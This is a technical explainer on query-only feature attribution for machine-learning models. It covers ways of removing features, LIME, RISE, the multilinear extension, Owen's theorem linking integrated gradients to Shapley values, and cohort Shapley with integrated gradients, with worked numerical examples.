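$$C_{xf}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\bigl(x^{(k)}-\bar x\bigr)\bigl(f(x^{(k)})-\bar f\bigr),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar f$ are the averages. Kim and colleagues prove that, for variations close to one another, this is approximately $C_{xx}\nabla f(x)$, the gradient multiplied by the covariance matrix of the variations. With plain Gaussian noise, the covariance matrix is on average $\sigma^2$ times the identity and the formula is the score-function estimator again, apart from the factor $\sigma^2$ and the subtracted averages. With realistic variations, the matrix suppresses every direction in which plausible pictures don't differ. The estimate is a weighted sum of the differences $x^{(k)}-\bar x$, so it can only point from one plausible picture towards another.

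For a classifier, the method combines the outputs for all the classes to follow the log-probability of the class of interest. If four classes have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first is the class of interest, its output gets weight 0.3 and each of the others gets −0.1. The final maps average over the colour channels and show absolute values, so they don't show whether a region raised or lowered the probability.

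Kim and colleagues tested FreeMCG on ImageNet photographs and chest X-rays with a ResNet-50 classifier. They used ROAD, a deletion test that replaces removed pixels with values interpolated from nearby ones, so that the shape of the removed region reveals less information. Confidence fell faster with FreeMCG than with the plain gradient, IG or the gradient multiplied by the input, all of which had white-box access, and almost as fast as with SHAP, which they treat as the reference. Editing images with FreeMCG's gradient estimate changed the classifier's prediction for 51.5% of images, against 85.8% and 61.7% for two methods that used the exact gradient. In a user study, people rated FreeMCG's edits as the most noticeable and the most realistic.

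FreeMCG has drawbacks that the deletion curves don't show. It needs a diffusion model trained on the right kind of images, and its scores depend on that model as well as on the classifier. If two pixels always change together in realistic images and the classifier uses only one of them, both receive the same score, so the dummy property fails. A feature that never varies in realistic images gets a score of zero even if the classifier relies on it. The method also uses no baseline or path, so there is no total for the scores to add up to.

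### Inputs that cannot change slightly

All of these methods assume that a feature can be changed slightly and the input will still be valid. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is no small change to the word "not" or to an applicant's marital status. A program may store such values as numbers, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, and a user can't add numerical noise to the input of a model that accepts only text. Software with white-box access can often add noise to a language model's internal word vectors instead, but a user with only query access can't reach them.

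According to Cai and colleagues, earlier work on gradient estimation focused on image classifiers. Their method, GEFA, estimates gradients in a different space so that it can handle any type of input. For example, a user may not be able to alter a word slightly but can submit the sentence without it, and the probability of leaving the word out can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

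## Replacing raw features with on-off switches

An explainer can give every feature of any input an on-off switch and attribute the model's output to the switches. In a sentence, for example, turning off a switch could leave out a word. The space of switch settings is called the proxy space because it stands in for the space of raw feature values. It has the same form for table rows, images and text. The scores depend on the choice of what each switch controls and what the model receives when a switch is off.

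### From switches to real inputs

A mask is one setting of the switches, a vector $z$ of $d$ zeros and ones. The mask $(1,0,1)$ keeps features 1 and 3 and removes feature 2, so it represents the coalition {1, 3}. A model can't read a mask, so the explainer needs a map that turns each mask into a real input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, write this map as $h_x$. The subscript is there because the map depends on the explicand $x$. The mask contains only zeros and ones, and the map supplies the actual words, pixels or numbers. A mask of all ones always gives back $x$. The value function is then

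$$v(S)=f(h_x(z)),\qquad S=\{i: z_i=1\}.$$

For a table row, the map can give removed features their baseline values, as before. Suppose a refused applicant earns 30,000 dollars a year, owes 20,000 and has been in the same job for two years, while the baseline applicant earns 45,000, owes 10,000 and has been in the same job for six. The mask $(1,0,1)$ produces an applicant who earns 30,000, owes 10,000 and has been in the same job for two years. The same rule works for entries that aren't numbers, such as marital status.

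For an image, one switch usually controls a whole region. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The map leaves a patch unchanged if its switch is on and paints it grey if its switch is off. Cutting a photograph into 50 patches replaces hundreds of thousands of numbers with 50 switches.

In a sentence, each word can have its own switch. The mask $(1,1,1,0,1)$ turns "The service was not good" into "The service was good". The map could instead replace "not" with a placeholder, and a switch could control a whole phrase.

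The explanation therefore doesn't have to use the same features as the model. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a text classifier may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, while the explanation uses words.

### What to put in place of a removed feature

Few models accept an input with missing features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explanation methods all work by removing features, and list more than ten ways to remove them. Three of these ways are especially common in work on Shapley values.

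The simplest is the fixed baseline used so far, but its scores depend on what the baseline values mean. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) sets removed features to zero, so its map multiplies the row by the mask. But zero is often an arbitrary code. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues use an all-zeros baseline to explain the same prediction about a man twice. His gender gets a score of zero when the data code "male" as 0, and −10 when they code it as 1. A fixed baseline also gives no credit to a feature that already matches it, so with a black baseline, the black parts of a dog can't contribute to the score for "dog".

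Marginal removal averages over many replacements drawn from the data:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S;\,X_{N\setminus S})\bigr].$$

The explainer replaces the values of the removed features with those from a random row $X$ of a dataset. With 100 such rows, each mask takes 100 queries instead of one. Since this averages the baseline value function over 100 baselines, the Shapley values are the average of the 100 sets of baseline Shapley values.

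Conditional removal draws only replacements that are plausible given the kept features:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

If the explainer keeps an applicant's high income, for instance, the replacement for the tax bill has to be high as well. This is harder to compute, because the explainer must know how the features vary together, and querying the model can't reveal that. Averaging over the matching rows of a dataset fails when features are continuous, because few rows match. In the extreme case, every value in the explicand is unique. The first feature the explainer reveals then identifies the row and gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the data for a linear model of diabetes progression, all ten features had identical scores.

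An explainer can instead train a generative model to fill in the removed features, or train a surrogate model to predict the black box's average output from the kept features alone. The 2022 survey describes these as the most promising options. Both work with query-only access, but the scores depend on how good the extra model is.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional removal. They approximate this with marginal removal, which gives the same result if the features are independent. They then approximate marginal removal by setting removed features to their average values, which gives the same result if the model is also linear. According to Covert and colleagues, the widely used SHAP software uses marginal removal by default, so it computes an approximation of SHAP values as originally defined.

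### One model, three sets of exact Shapley values

Suppose a lender gets each applicant's homeownership status from two databases that always agree. Half of all applicants own a home. The model uses only the first database and returns 1 for owners and 0 for everyone else, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. The explicand is an owner, $(1,1)$, and the fixed baseline is $(0,0)$.

| Removal | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Shapley values |
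|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |

The rows differ because each kind of removal defines a different $v$. With the fixed baseline, the scores divide the difference between an owner and a non-owner. With marginal removal, they divide the difference between an owner and the average applicant, and all of it still goes to the feature that the model reads. With conditional removal, the second entry determines the first, so $v(\{2\})$ is 1 and the two features share the credit equally. All of the scores are exact, so more queries would not bring them closer together.

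*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a more general version of this example, in which the second feature matches the first with probability $p$. The conditional value of $v(\{2\})$ is then $p$, and the unused feature's score is $(p-0.5)/2$. If the two databases agree 90% of the time, the used feature scores 0.3 and the unused one 0.2. The unused feature's score is zero only when the databases are unrelated ($p = 0.5$).

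Dependence can also run one way, as when a postcode determines the region but not the reverse. *RelShap* (2026) works through a linear model in which the first feature determines the second. When the explainer uses this relation in that direction only, half of the second feature's marginal score moves to the first.

Researchers disagree about whether an unused feature should ever get credit. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that it shouldn't. If a lender has deliberately left a protected characteristic out of the model, a non-zero score for it would wrongly suggest that the model uses it. Covert and colleagues defend conditional removal as the only option consistent with the rules of probability. If $f(x)$ is the true probability of default given everything in the file, the conditional average is the true probability given only the kept entries. The other averages generally don't have this meaning.

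Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal score was zero. Its conditional scores were substantial because it correlates with features the model uses. Those conditional scores would mislead someone who wants to know what the model computes, but could help someone who suspects that a model is using permitted features to stand in for a forbidden one.

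They then tested both kinds of removal on two practical tasks. For loans, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set the top-ranked ones to their average values one after another, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The marginal ranking did much better. This was almost guaranteed because the model was a logistic regression, whose log odds are linear in the features. The marginal score of feature $i$ is then $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is its coefficient and $\mu_i$ its average. Setting the feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly this amount.

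The other task was to find the genes that affect a drug response. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave some credit to genes that the model didn't use. This is better evidence than the loan test because the right answer didn't depend on either definition, although that answer was about which genes affected the response, not which ones the model used.

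Marginal or baseline removal therefore seems the better default for auditing a model through queries, and conditional removal is useful for questions about the data. A score is hard to interpret without knowing how the features were removed, and Sarpong and Commey recommend that every study report the removal method.

### How LIME and RISE use masks

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the black box's answers:

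1. Draw a random mask by choosing how many features to keep and then which ones.
2. Turn the mask into a real input and query the model.
3. Give the answer a weight that is larger the closer the masked input is to the explicand.
4. After many queries, fit a linear function $g(z)=w_0+w_1z_1+\dots+w_dz_d$ to the weighted answers by least squares.

The coefficient $w_i$ is the score of feature $i$. To keep the explanation short, LIME usually selects a few features and scores only those. The function $g$ is a surrogate model, and how well it fits the answers gives some indication of whether a linear explanation is adequate.

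An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows how useful word switches can be. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" was right on 94% of posts it had not seen. LIME showed that for one post the prediction depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting", which came from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

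LIME's scores aren't Shapley values in general. For the earlier example $f=2x_1+4x_2x_3^2$, suppose the explainer uses all eight masks and doubles the weight for each additional feature kept. The coefficients are 2, 8/3 and 8/3, which add up to 22/3, whereas Shapley values would add up to 6, the rise in the output. Lundberg and Lee proved that a different weighting makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

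Covert and colleagues note that LIME removes a categorical feature from tabular data by replacing its value with a random different one, so "married" can become anything except "married". The replacement then carries information about the original value, so in their view the method doesn't fully remove the feature.

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) uses masks without fitting a model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the average output over all masks that keep it:

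$$r_i=\mathbb E\bigl[f(h_x(z))\mid z_i=1\bigr]\approx\frac{1}{np}\sum_{k=1}^n f\bigl(h_x(z^{(k)})\bigr)\,z_i^{(k)},$$

where $p$ is the probability of keeping a pixel and removed pixels become zero. If the score for "goldfish" tends to be high when a pixel is visible, the pixel is important.

A separate switch for every pixel would require too many samples, and the speckled images could confuse the classifier. RISE therefore draws masks on a coarse grid, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image and shifts them by a random amount. The enlarged masks contain values between 0 and 1, so they dim some pixels instead of removing them. Petsiuk and colleagues prefer these masks to super-pixels, which may not follow the parts of the image that matter to the classifier. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE with 4,000 masks on an 8-by-8 grid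 as a query-only control for methods that need white-box access.

A RISE score is an average output, not a difference between outputs, so it has no natural zero. With on-off switches and $p=1/2$, all three features of the earlier example get a score of 3. A fourth feature that the model ignored would get 2, the average output over all masks. RISE scores can rank pixels, but they don't divide the output among them and can't directly show whether a pixel raised or lowered the output.

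### From on-off switches to probabilities

Masks are still discrete, so there is no gradient with respect to a switch. There is one with respect to the probability that the switch is on. Let the explainer keep each feature $i$ independently with probability $p_i$, and let $F(p)$ be the expected output:

$$F(p)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}v(S)\prod_{i\in S}p_i\prod_{j\notin S}(1-p_j).$$

The product is the probability of drawing the coalition $S$. Owen (1972) introduced this function in *Multilinear Extensions of Games* and named it the multilinear extension. It is linear in each $p_i$ when the others are fixed, and it equals $v$ when all the probabilities are 0 or 1.

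Take the two-word review "not good" and a classifier that returns the probability that a review is positive. Suppose it returns 0.5 for an empty review, 0.3 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". If $p_1$ is the probability of keeping "not" and $p_2$ the probability of keeping "good", then

$$F(p)=0.5-0.2p_1+0.4p_2-0.6p_1p_2.$$

This is a smooth function of the two probabilities. $F$ is a polynomial whatever the model, be it a neural network, a decision tree or a program that reads text, because the model enters the formula only through the $2^d$ numbers $v(S)$, which don't depend on $p$. For example, suppose a tree returns 1 for applicants with a high income and low debt and 0 for everyone else. If the explicand meets both conditions and the baseline meets neither, then $F(p)=p_1p_2$, which has a useful gradient even though the tree doesn't.

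The derivative of $F$ also has a simple meaning. Let $S$ be a random coalition of the features other than $i$, drawn with their own probabilities. Feature $i$ joins it with probability $p_i$ and stays out with probability $1-p_i$, so

$$F(p)=p_i\,\mathbb E[v(S\cup\{i\})]+(1-p_i)\,\mathbb E[v(S)].$$

Neither expectation depends on $p_i$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}(p)=\mathbb E\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

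which is the expected marginal contribution of feature $i$. In the review, the slope for "not" is $-0.2-0.6p_2$. If "good" is never present, adding "not" lowers the output by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3. If "good" is always present, adding "not" lowers it by 0.8, from 0.9 to 0.1. The −0.6 measures how much the two words interact, and *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) shows that many standard measures of interaction are averages of such mixed derivatives of $F$.

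When all the probabilities equal the same number $t$, the slope becomes

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}(t,\dots,t)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}t^{|S|}(1-t)^{d-1-|S|}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

At $t=0$, the slope is the effect of adding feature $i$ to the baseline, and at $t=1$, it is the effect of removing feature $i$ from the explicand. The slope at $t=1/2$ is the Banzhaf value, another way of dividing credit in game theory, and the average slope over all $t$ from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026, *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*).

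LIME and RISE are both closely related to $F$. If an explainer keeps each feature independently with probability $t$ and fits a linear function with equal weights, the coefficients approach the slopes of $F$ at $(t,\dots,t)$ as the number of masks grows. In the LIME example, doubling a mask's weight for each feature it keeps is equivalent to setting $t=2/3$. Under the same sampling, the RISE score for feature $i$ is $F+(1-t)\,\partial F/\partial p_i$. RISE therefore ranks features in the same order as an equally weighted linear fit, apart from the effects of sampling error and mask smoothing.

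Like the Gaussian-smoothed model $f_\sigma$, $F$ is an average over random inputs, but it avoids the bias that breaks completeness in GEEX. That bias arises because Gaussian noise changes the function even at the baseline and the explicand. Switches are no longer random when every probability is 0 or 1, so with a fixed baseline, $F$ equals $f(x')$ when all the probabilities are 0 and $f(x)$ when they are all 1. Between these ends, $F$ generally differs from the model's output at intermediate feature values. In the three-feature example, $F(p)=2p_1+4p_2p_3$ is 2 when every probability is one half, while the model's output halfway between the baseline and the explicand is 1.5.

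### Coarse features and unrealistic inputs

Each switch gives its whole region one score, so the explanation can't show which pixels inside the region mattered. On the 299-by-299 images that Inception V3 takes, each cell of an 8-by-8 grid covers about 1,400 pixels. Smaller regions show more detail but require more queries. The presence or absence of patches also can't explain predictions based on properties that don't belong to any region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

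Masked inputs may also resemble nothing in the training data, as with a photograph covered in grey patches or a sentence with missing words. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a mask can also add evidence. If the visible part of an image on a plain background is oval, a classifier may label it a balloon. Blurring a region avoids sharp edges, but Covert and colleagues note that large shapes such as mountains remain recognisable.

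Table rows have the same problem when features are correlated. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the inputs that marginal removal produces for a model with two correlated features, and some lie well outside the training data. A model may behave differently on such inputs than on realistic ones.

Querying a model only on realistic inputs can't always reveal which features it uses. In the two-database example, a model that reads the first database, one that reads the second and one that averages them return the same output for every real applicant. Marginal removal gives them different scores, (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), but to do so it must query applicants listed as homeowners in one database but not the other. Conditional removal never queries these impossible applicants and gives all three models the same scores, so an auditor can't use it to find out which database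 the lender's model reads.

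## When path-based attribution equals the Shapley value

The multilinear extension $F(p)$, the model's expected output when features are switched on at random with probabilities $p$, has a gradient for any model. A path method can therefore use $F$ in place of the model and move from all features off to all features on. If the path is a straight line, the scores are exactly the Shapley values. Integrated gradients (IG) on the raw features matches the Shapley value only for special functions, and the two can differ greatly on real neural networks.

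### Owen's theorem

Owen proved in 1972 that the Shapley value is the average slope of $F$ along the diagonal of the cube of probabilities:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

In the proxy space, the baseline is all zeros and the explicand is all ones. Every coordinate differs by 1 between them, so the right-hand side is the IG score of feature $i$ for $F$.

At $(t,\dots,t)$, the slope is the sum of feature $i$'s marginal contributions $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, each weighted by $t^s(1-t)^{d-1-s}$, where $s=|S|$. Only the weights depend on $t$, so it remains to show that

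$$\int_0^1t^s(1-t)^{d-1-s}\,dt=\frac{s!\,(d-1-s)!}{d!}.$$

This result follows from repeated integration by parts, but it can also be proved using probability. Suppose each of the $d$ features switches on at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1. If feature $i$ switches on at time $t$, the probability that the $s$ features in $S$ switch on earlier and the other $d-1-s$ later is $t^s(1-t)^{d-1-s}$. Averaging over $t$ gives the left-hand side, which is therefore the probability that the features before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. All $d!$ orders are equally likely, and $s!\,(d-1-s)!$ of them put exactly $S$ before $i$, so this probability also equals the right-hand side. These are the weights in the Shapley value, which completes the proof.

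The proof uses only the numbers $v(S)$, so it holds for every model and every way of removing features. The scores are exact for whichever value function the explainer uses.

In the running example, $F(p)=2p_1+4p_2p_3$. Its slopes along the diagonal are 2, $4t$ and $4t$, which average to the Shapley values (2, 2, 2). For the review "not good", the slopes are $-0.2-0.6t$ for "not" and $0.4-0.6t$ for "good", which average to −0.5 and 0.1. These add up to −0.4, the output for the full review (0.1) minus the output for the empty one (0.5).

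*TN-SHAP-G* points out that each slope along the diagonal is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $d-1$, so its values at $d$ points determine the integral exactly. Computing those values is harder because each is an average over $2^{d-1}$ coalitions, which an explainer has to estimate from a sample of queries when there are many features.

### Other paths through the cube of switches

A path can also follow the edges of the cube, switching on one feature at a time. Because $F$ is linear in each probability, its slope is constant along an edge and equals the marginal contribution of the feature being switched on. In the running example, switching on features 1, 2 and 3 in that order gives the scores (2, 0, 4), and the order 1, 3, 2 gives (2, 4, 0). The average over all six orders is (2, 2, 2), which is the Shapley value by definition. The diagonal path gives the same scores as averaging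 over all $d!$ orders.

Random switching times also describe the paths in between, provided no probability ever falls along the path. In that case, $p_i(t)$ is the probability that feature $i$ has switched on by time $t$, and the path's score for feature $i$ is the feature's expected marginal contribution when the features switch on at those random times. This score is a weighted average of the feature's marginal contributions over orders. On the diagonal, all the features have the same distribution of switching times, so all orders get the same weight.

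For example, let $p_2=t$ and $p_3=t^2$. Feature 3 then arrives after feature 2 with probability $\int_0^1t\cdot2t\,dt=2/3$. The later of the two adds 4, so feature 2 scores 4/3 and feature 3 scores 8/3.

Sun and Sundararajan prove a more general result for multilinear functions. Any attribution method is a weighted average over orders if it satisfies completeness and additivity, gives a score of zero to features that have no effect between the two inputs, and never gives a score of the wrong sign to a feature whose increase can only raise the output. The weights may depend on the two inputs.

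At the centre of the cube, where the gradient gives the Banzhaf value, $t^s(1-t)^{d-1-s}$ equals $1/2^{d-1}$, so every coalition gets the same weight whatever its size. In the running example this gives (2, 2, 2) again. When features interact only in pairs, the slope is linear in $t$, so its value at the midpoint equals its average.

Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ when three or more features interact. Suppose the output is 1 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise, so that $F=p_1p_2p_3$. On the diagonal, where every $p_i=t$, the partial derivative with respect to each $p_i$ is $t^2$. Its average over the diagonal is 1/3, which is each feature's Shapley value, and its value at the centre is 1/4, which is each feature's Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf values therefore add up to 3/4, although the output rises by 1. Computing them takes less work because they need a single gradient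 instead of an integral, but they don't satisfy completeness in general.

### Integrated gradients on raw features

Sarpong and Commey call path methods the continuous analogue of methods that average over coalitions. On $F$ the analogy is an equality, but on raw features it is looser. For $f=2x_1+4x_2x_3^2$, with baseline (0, 0, 0) and explicand (1, 1, 1), the slopes at $(t,t,t)$ are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}=2,\qquad\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}=4x_3^2=4t^2,\qquad\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_3}=8x_2x_3=8t^2.$$

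Their averages are 2, 4/3 and 8/3, while the Shapley values are 2, 2 and 2. The square causes the whole difference. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* shows that IG divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, if the features are measured from the baseline. The Shapley value divides it equally. In that paper's example, $x_1^{100}x_2$ with both features rising from 0 to 2, IG gives the first feature 100/101 of the total.

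Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider that division fair because the first feature appears in the product a hundred times. Equal shares can also be defended, because setting either feature to zero makes the output zero.

IG's scores for the running example are the same as those from the path with $p_2=t$ and $p_3=t^2$. They match because the model becomes the multilinear function $2x_1+4x_2w$ if its third input is $w=x_3^2$, and the straight line in the old coordinates becomes that path in the new ones. IG on the raw features is therefore a weighted average over orders here too, with two thirds of the weight on orders that place feature 3 after feature 2. Running IG on the version that takes $w$ gives (2, 2, 2). Both versions compute the same prediction from the same information, so IG's scores depend on the scale used to record a feature.

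### When the two agree on raw features

Suppose every feature that differs between the two inputs is rescaled to be 0 at the baseline and 1 at the explicand. IG and the Shapley value are then equal whenever $f$ is a sum of differentiable terms, each of which does not change when any two of its variables are swapped.

To prove this, take one term $g$ that uses $k$ variables:

- On the diagonal, all $k$ variables have the same value, so by symmetry $g$ has the same slope in each of them. Their IG scores are therefore equal, and all other features score zero. By completeness, each of the $k$ scores is $(g(1,\dots,1)-g(0,\dots,0))/k$.
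- The Shapley value also gives the $k$ variables equal scores by the symmetry axiom and the other features zero by the dummy axiom. By efficiency, each of the $k$ scores is the same $(g(1,\dots,1)-g(0,\dots,0))/k$.

Both methods are linear, so they also agree on the sum of the terms. The differentiability requirement matters because $\max(x_1,x_2)$ is symmetric but has a kink at every point of the diagonal, where IG is undefined.

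Additive functions satisfy the condition because a term with one variable has no other variable to swap with. Multilinear functions satisfy it because each term is a plain product such as $x_1x_3$. Both kinds keep their form after rescaling, so the agreement holds for every baseline and explicand. The import bill from earlier, quantity times price times exchange rate, is multilinear, so its IG scores of about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1 are also its Shapley values.

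For other symmetric functions, IG and the Shapley value agree only for some pairs of explicand and baseline. Take $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with baseline (0, 0). For the explicand (1, 1), both methods give each feature 4. For the explicand (5, 1), rescaling the explicand to (1, 1) turns the function into $(5z_1+z_2)^3$, which is not symmetric. Sundararajan and Najmi calculate that IG gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

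Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, prove a version of the condition for products. (This is the statistician Art Owen, not the author of the 1972 theorem.) They show that IG equals the Shapley value on the unit cube if $f$ is a finite sum of products of the form

$$\prod_{i\in S}g(z_i),$$

where $S$ is a non-empty set of features and $g$ is a differentiable function. Both $S$ and $g$ can differ from one product to the next. Within a product, however, every variable must pass through the same $g$, which makes the product symmetric. Their examples include $x_1x_2+e^{x_1}e^{x_2}+\cos x_1\cos x_2$. They acknowledge that such interactions are "still quite special".

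Sun and Sundararajan state that the two methods agree for every pair of baseline and explicand if and only if $f$ is the sum of a multilinear and an additive function. This is consistent with the result of Hama and colleagues, who require agreement only for one fixed pair. The function $(x_1+x_2)^3$ satisfies only this weaker requirement.

For a fixed pair, symmetry is sufficient but not necessary for the two methods to agree. The function $x_1^2x_2+x_2^2x_3+x_3^2x_1$ can't be written as a sum of symmetric terms, but both methods give each feature a score of 1 between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Each feature appears once with a square and once without, so the differences between the methods on individual terms cancel.

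There is no particular reason to expect a trained network to satisfy any of these conditions, and an explainer with only query access can't inspect the network's formula to check. Working with $F$ avoids the problem because $F$ is always multilinear.

### Cohort Shapley with recorded predictions only

Hama and colleagues apply IG to the game used in cohort Shapley, a method that Mase, Owen and Seiler introduced in 2019. The method needs no new queries, only a table of past inputs and their predictions. The user decides when two values of a feature count as similar, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction over all rows similar to the explicand on every feature in $S$. The method suits systems such as COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts reoffending, for which researchers have only the predictions. It also avoids impossible combinations of features, but computing the Shapley values exactly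 again takes exponential time.

Their faster method, integrated gradients for cohort Shapley (IGCS), lowers the weight of dissimilar rows gradually instead of dropping them. Each feature has a setting $z_j$ between 0 and 1. If $J_i$ is the set of features on which row $i$ differs from the explicand, the row has weight

$$w_i(z)=\prod_{j\in J_i}(1-z_j),$$

and the value function is the weighted average prediction

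$$v(z)=\frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\,w_i(z)}{\sum_i w_i(z)}.$$

At the corners of the cube, every weight is 0 or 1 and $v(z)$ equals the cohort Shapley value function. Between the corners, $v(z)$ is smooth even if the features are categorical, because the gradient comes from the weights. IGCS integrates this gradient along the diagonal. With $n$ rows, computing each gradient takes time proportional to $nd$.

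The numerator and the denominator are both multilinear, but their ratio isn't, so IGCS doesn't equal cohort Shapley exactly. Hama and colleagues argue that the ratio is nearly multilinear when there are many features. The explicand's own row always has weight 1. A row that differs from it on hundreds of features has a weight with hundreds of factors below 1, which is tiny at most points of the cube. The denominator is then close to 1, and

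$$v(z)\approx f(x)+\sum_{x_i\neq x}\bigl(f(x_i)-f(x)\bigr)\,w_i(z),$$

which is multilinear. The next term in the expansion involves pairs of rows, and IGCS gives double weight there to features on which both rows differ from the explicand.

They also bound how much of the cube violates the approximation. If each of the $n$ other rows differs on at least a fraction $a$ of the features, the other rows have a total weight of $\epsilon$ or more on at most a share

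$$\frac{n^2}{\epsilon}\,e^{-\lfloor ad\rfloor/4}$$

of the cube. With 2,000 other rows, 1,024 features, $a=1/4$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this share is below $10^{-19}$.

However, this doesn't show that the scores are close. Where the other rows have almost no weight, $v(z)$ is already close to $f(x)$, so little change is left to divide among the features. With the same numbers, the total weight of the other rows falls below 0.01 before $t=0.05$, so nearly all the change that IGCS divides happens in the first 5% of the path, where the approximation is unreliable. Whether IGCS is close to cohort Shapley has to be tested experimentally.

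One experiment used a neural network that predicts the combined mass of two colliding electrons from 16 features, few enough to compute cohort Shapley exactly. Hama and colleagues ranked the features for each of 2,000 collisions and scored the rankings with insertion and deletion tests. The score is the area between the test curve and a straight line joining its ends, and higher is better. They ran a conditional version, which averages the predictions of similar rows, and an interventional one, which queries the network with mixtures of two rows. They also tested KernelSHAP, a standard estimator of Shapley values that queries such mixtures.

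| Method | Conditional insertion | Conditional deletion | Interventional insertion | Interventional deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 10.213 | 9.176 | 5.807 | 5.884 |
| IGCS | 9.726 | 8.835 | 6.077 | 6.176 |
| IG | 2.260 | 2.192 | 18.289 | 16.315 |
| KernelSHAP | not tested | not tested | 18.535 | 16.752 |

IGCS scores within about 5% of cohort Shapley on all four tests, even though the bound is useless for so few features. IG and KernelSHAP also score close to each other. But each pair does well only on the version of the test that removes features the way its methods do, so the table can't show which kind of explanation is better. Methods with similar scores may still give different attributions, because these tests depend only on the order of the features.

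In the larger experiment, the model predicted how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, using 1,024 binary features recording which chemical fragments the molecule contains. Cohort Shapley is impossible to compute exactly with this many features, so Hama and colleagues compared IGCS with a version of cohort Shapley that samples random feature orders. IGCS with 50 steps took 0.5 seconds per molecule and scored 0.318 for insertion and 0.637 for deletion. Sampling took 75 seconds for half a million samples and scored 0.149 and 0.179.

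The attributions were also chemically plausible. For example, nitrogen, which helps a molecule dissolve in water, lowered the predicted preference for fat. IGCS is more practical here, but since the sampled scores were still rising with more samples, we can't tell from this experiment how close IGCS is to exact cohort Shapley. For one molecule, the IGCS scores added up to 1.620 instead of 1.658, a gap that Hama and colleagues attribute to the numerical integration.

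### How much the choice of path matters

When the two methods disagree on raw features, the path determines how they divide interactions between features. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) points out that the path also determines which model outputs contribute to the explanation. IG depends on the model's behaviour along the diagonal of the box between baseline and explicand, while the Shapley value depends only on the model's outputs at the corners.

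Ward and colleagues (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, compared Shapley values with Generalized Integrated Gradients, a straight-line method that also handles models with jumps. They show that the two give the same scores for sums of one-feature functions and two-feature products. In their experiments with different amounts of missing data, the Shapley values were less consistent, which they attribute to edge paths straying further from the training data. They therefore recommend the straight line unless there is a good reason to choose another path.

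This concern is reasonable when the model is a network and the features are continuous. Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar point about images: with a black baseline, IG uses darker versions of the photograph, whereas baseline Shapley uses versions with some pixels blacked out. But a straight-line path can also pass through inputs unlike the data, such as an applicant whose marital status is halfway between single and married. Consistent scores may also all misstate what happens when a feature is removed.

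*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) instead proposes searching for the path that maximizes the variance of the scores, so that a few features get most of the credit. In the running example, this rule would choose either (2, 0, 4) or (2, 4, 0). Both are complete, but the output depends equally on features 2 and 3, so nothing justifies giving one of them all the credit for their interaction. The rule makes an attribution map easier to read, but it doesn't make the map describe the model more accurately.

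Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, connect the two methods with a family of paths. Their method, Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, has a step size $m$:

1. Put the features in a random order and divide them into groups of $m$.
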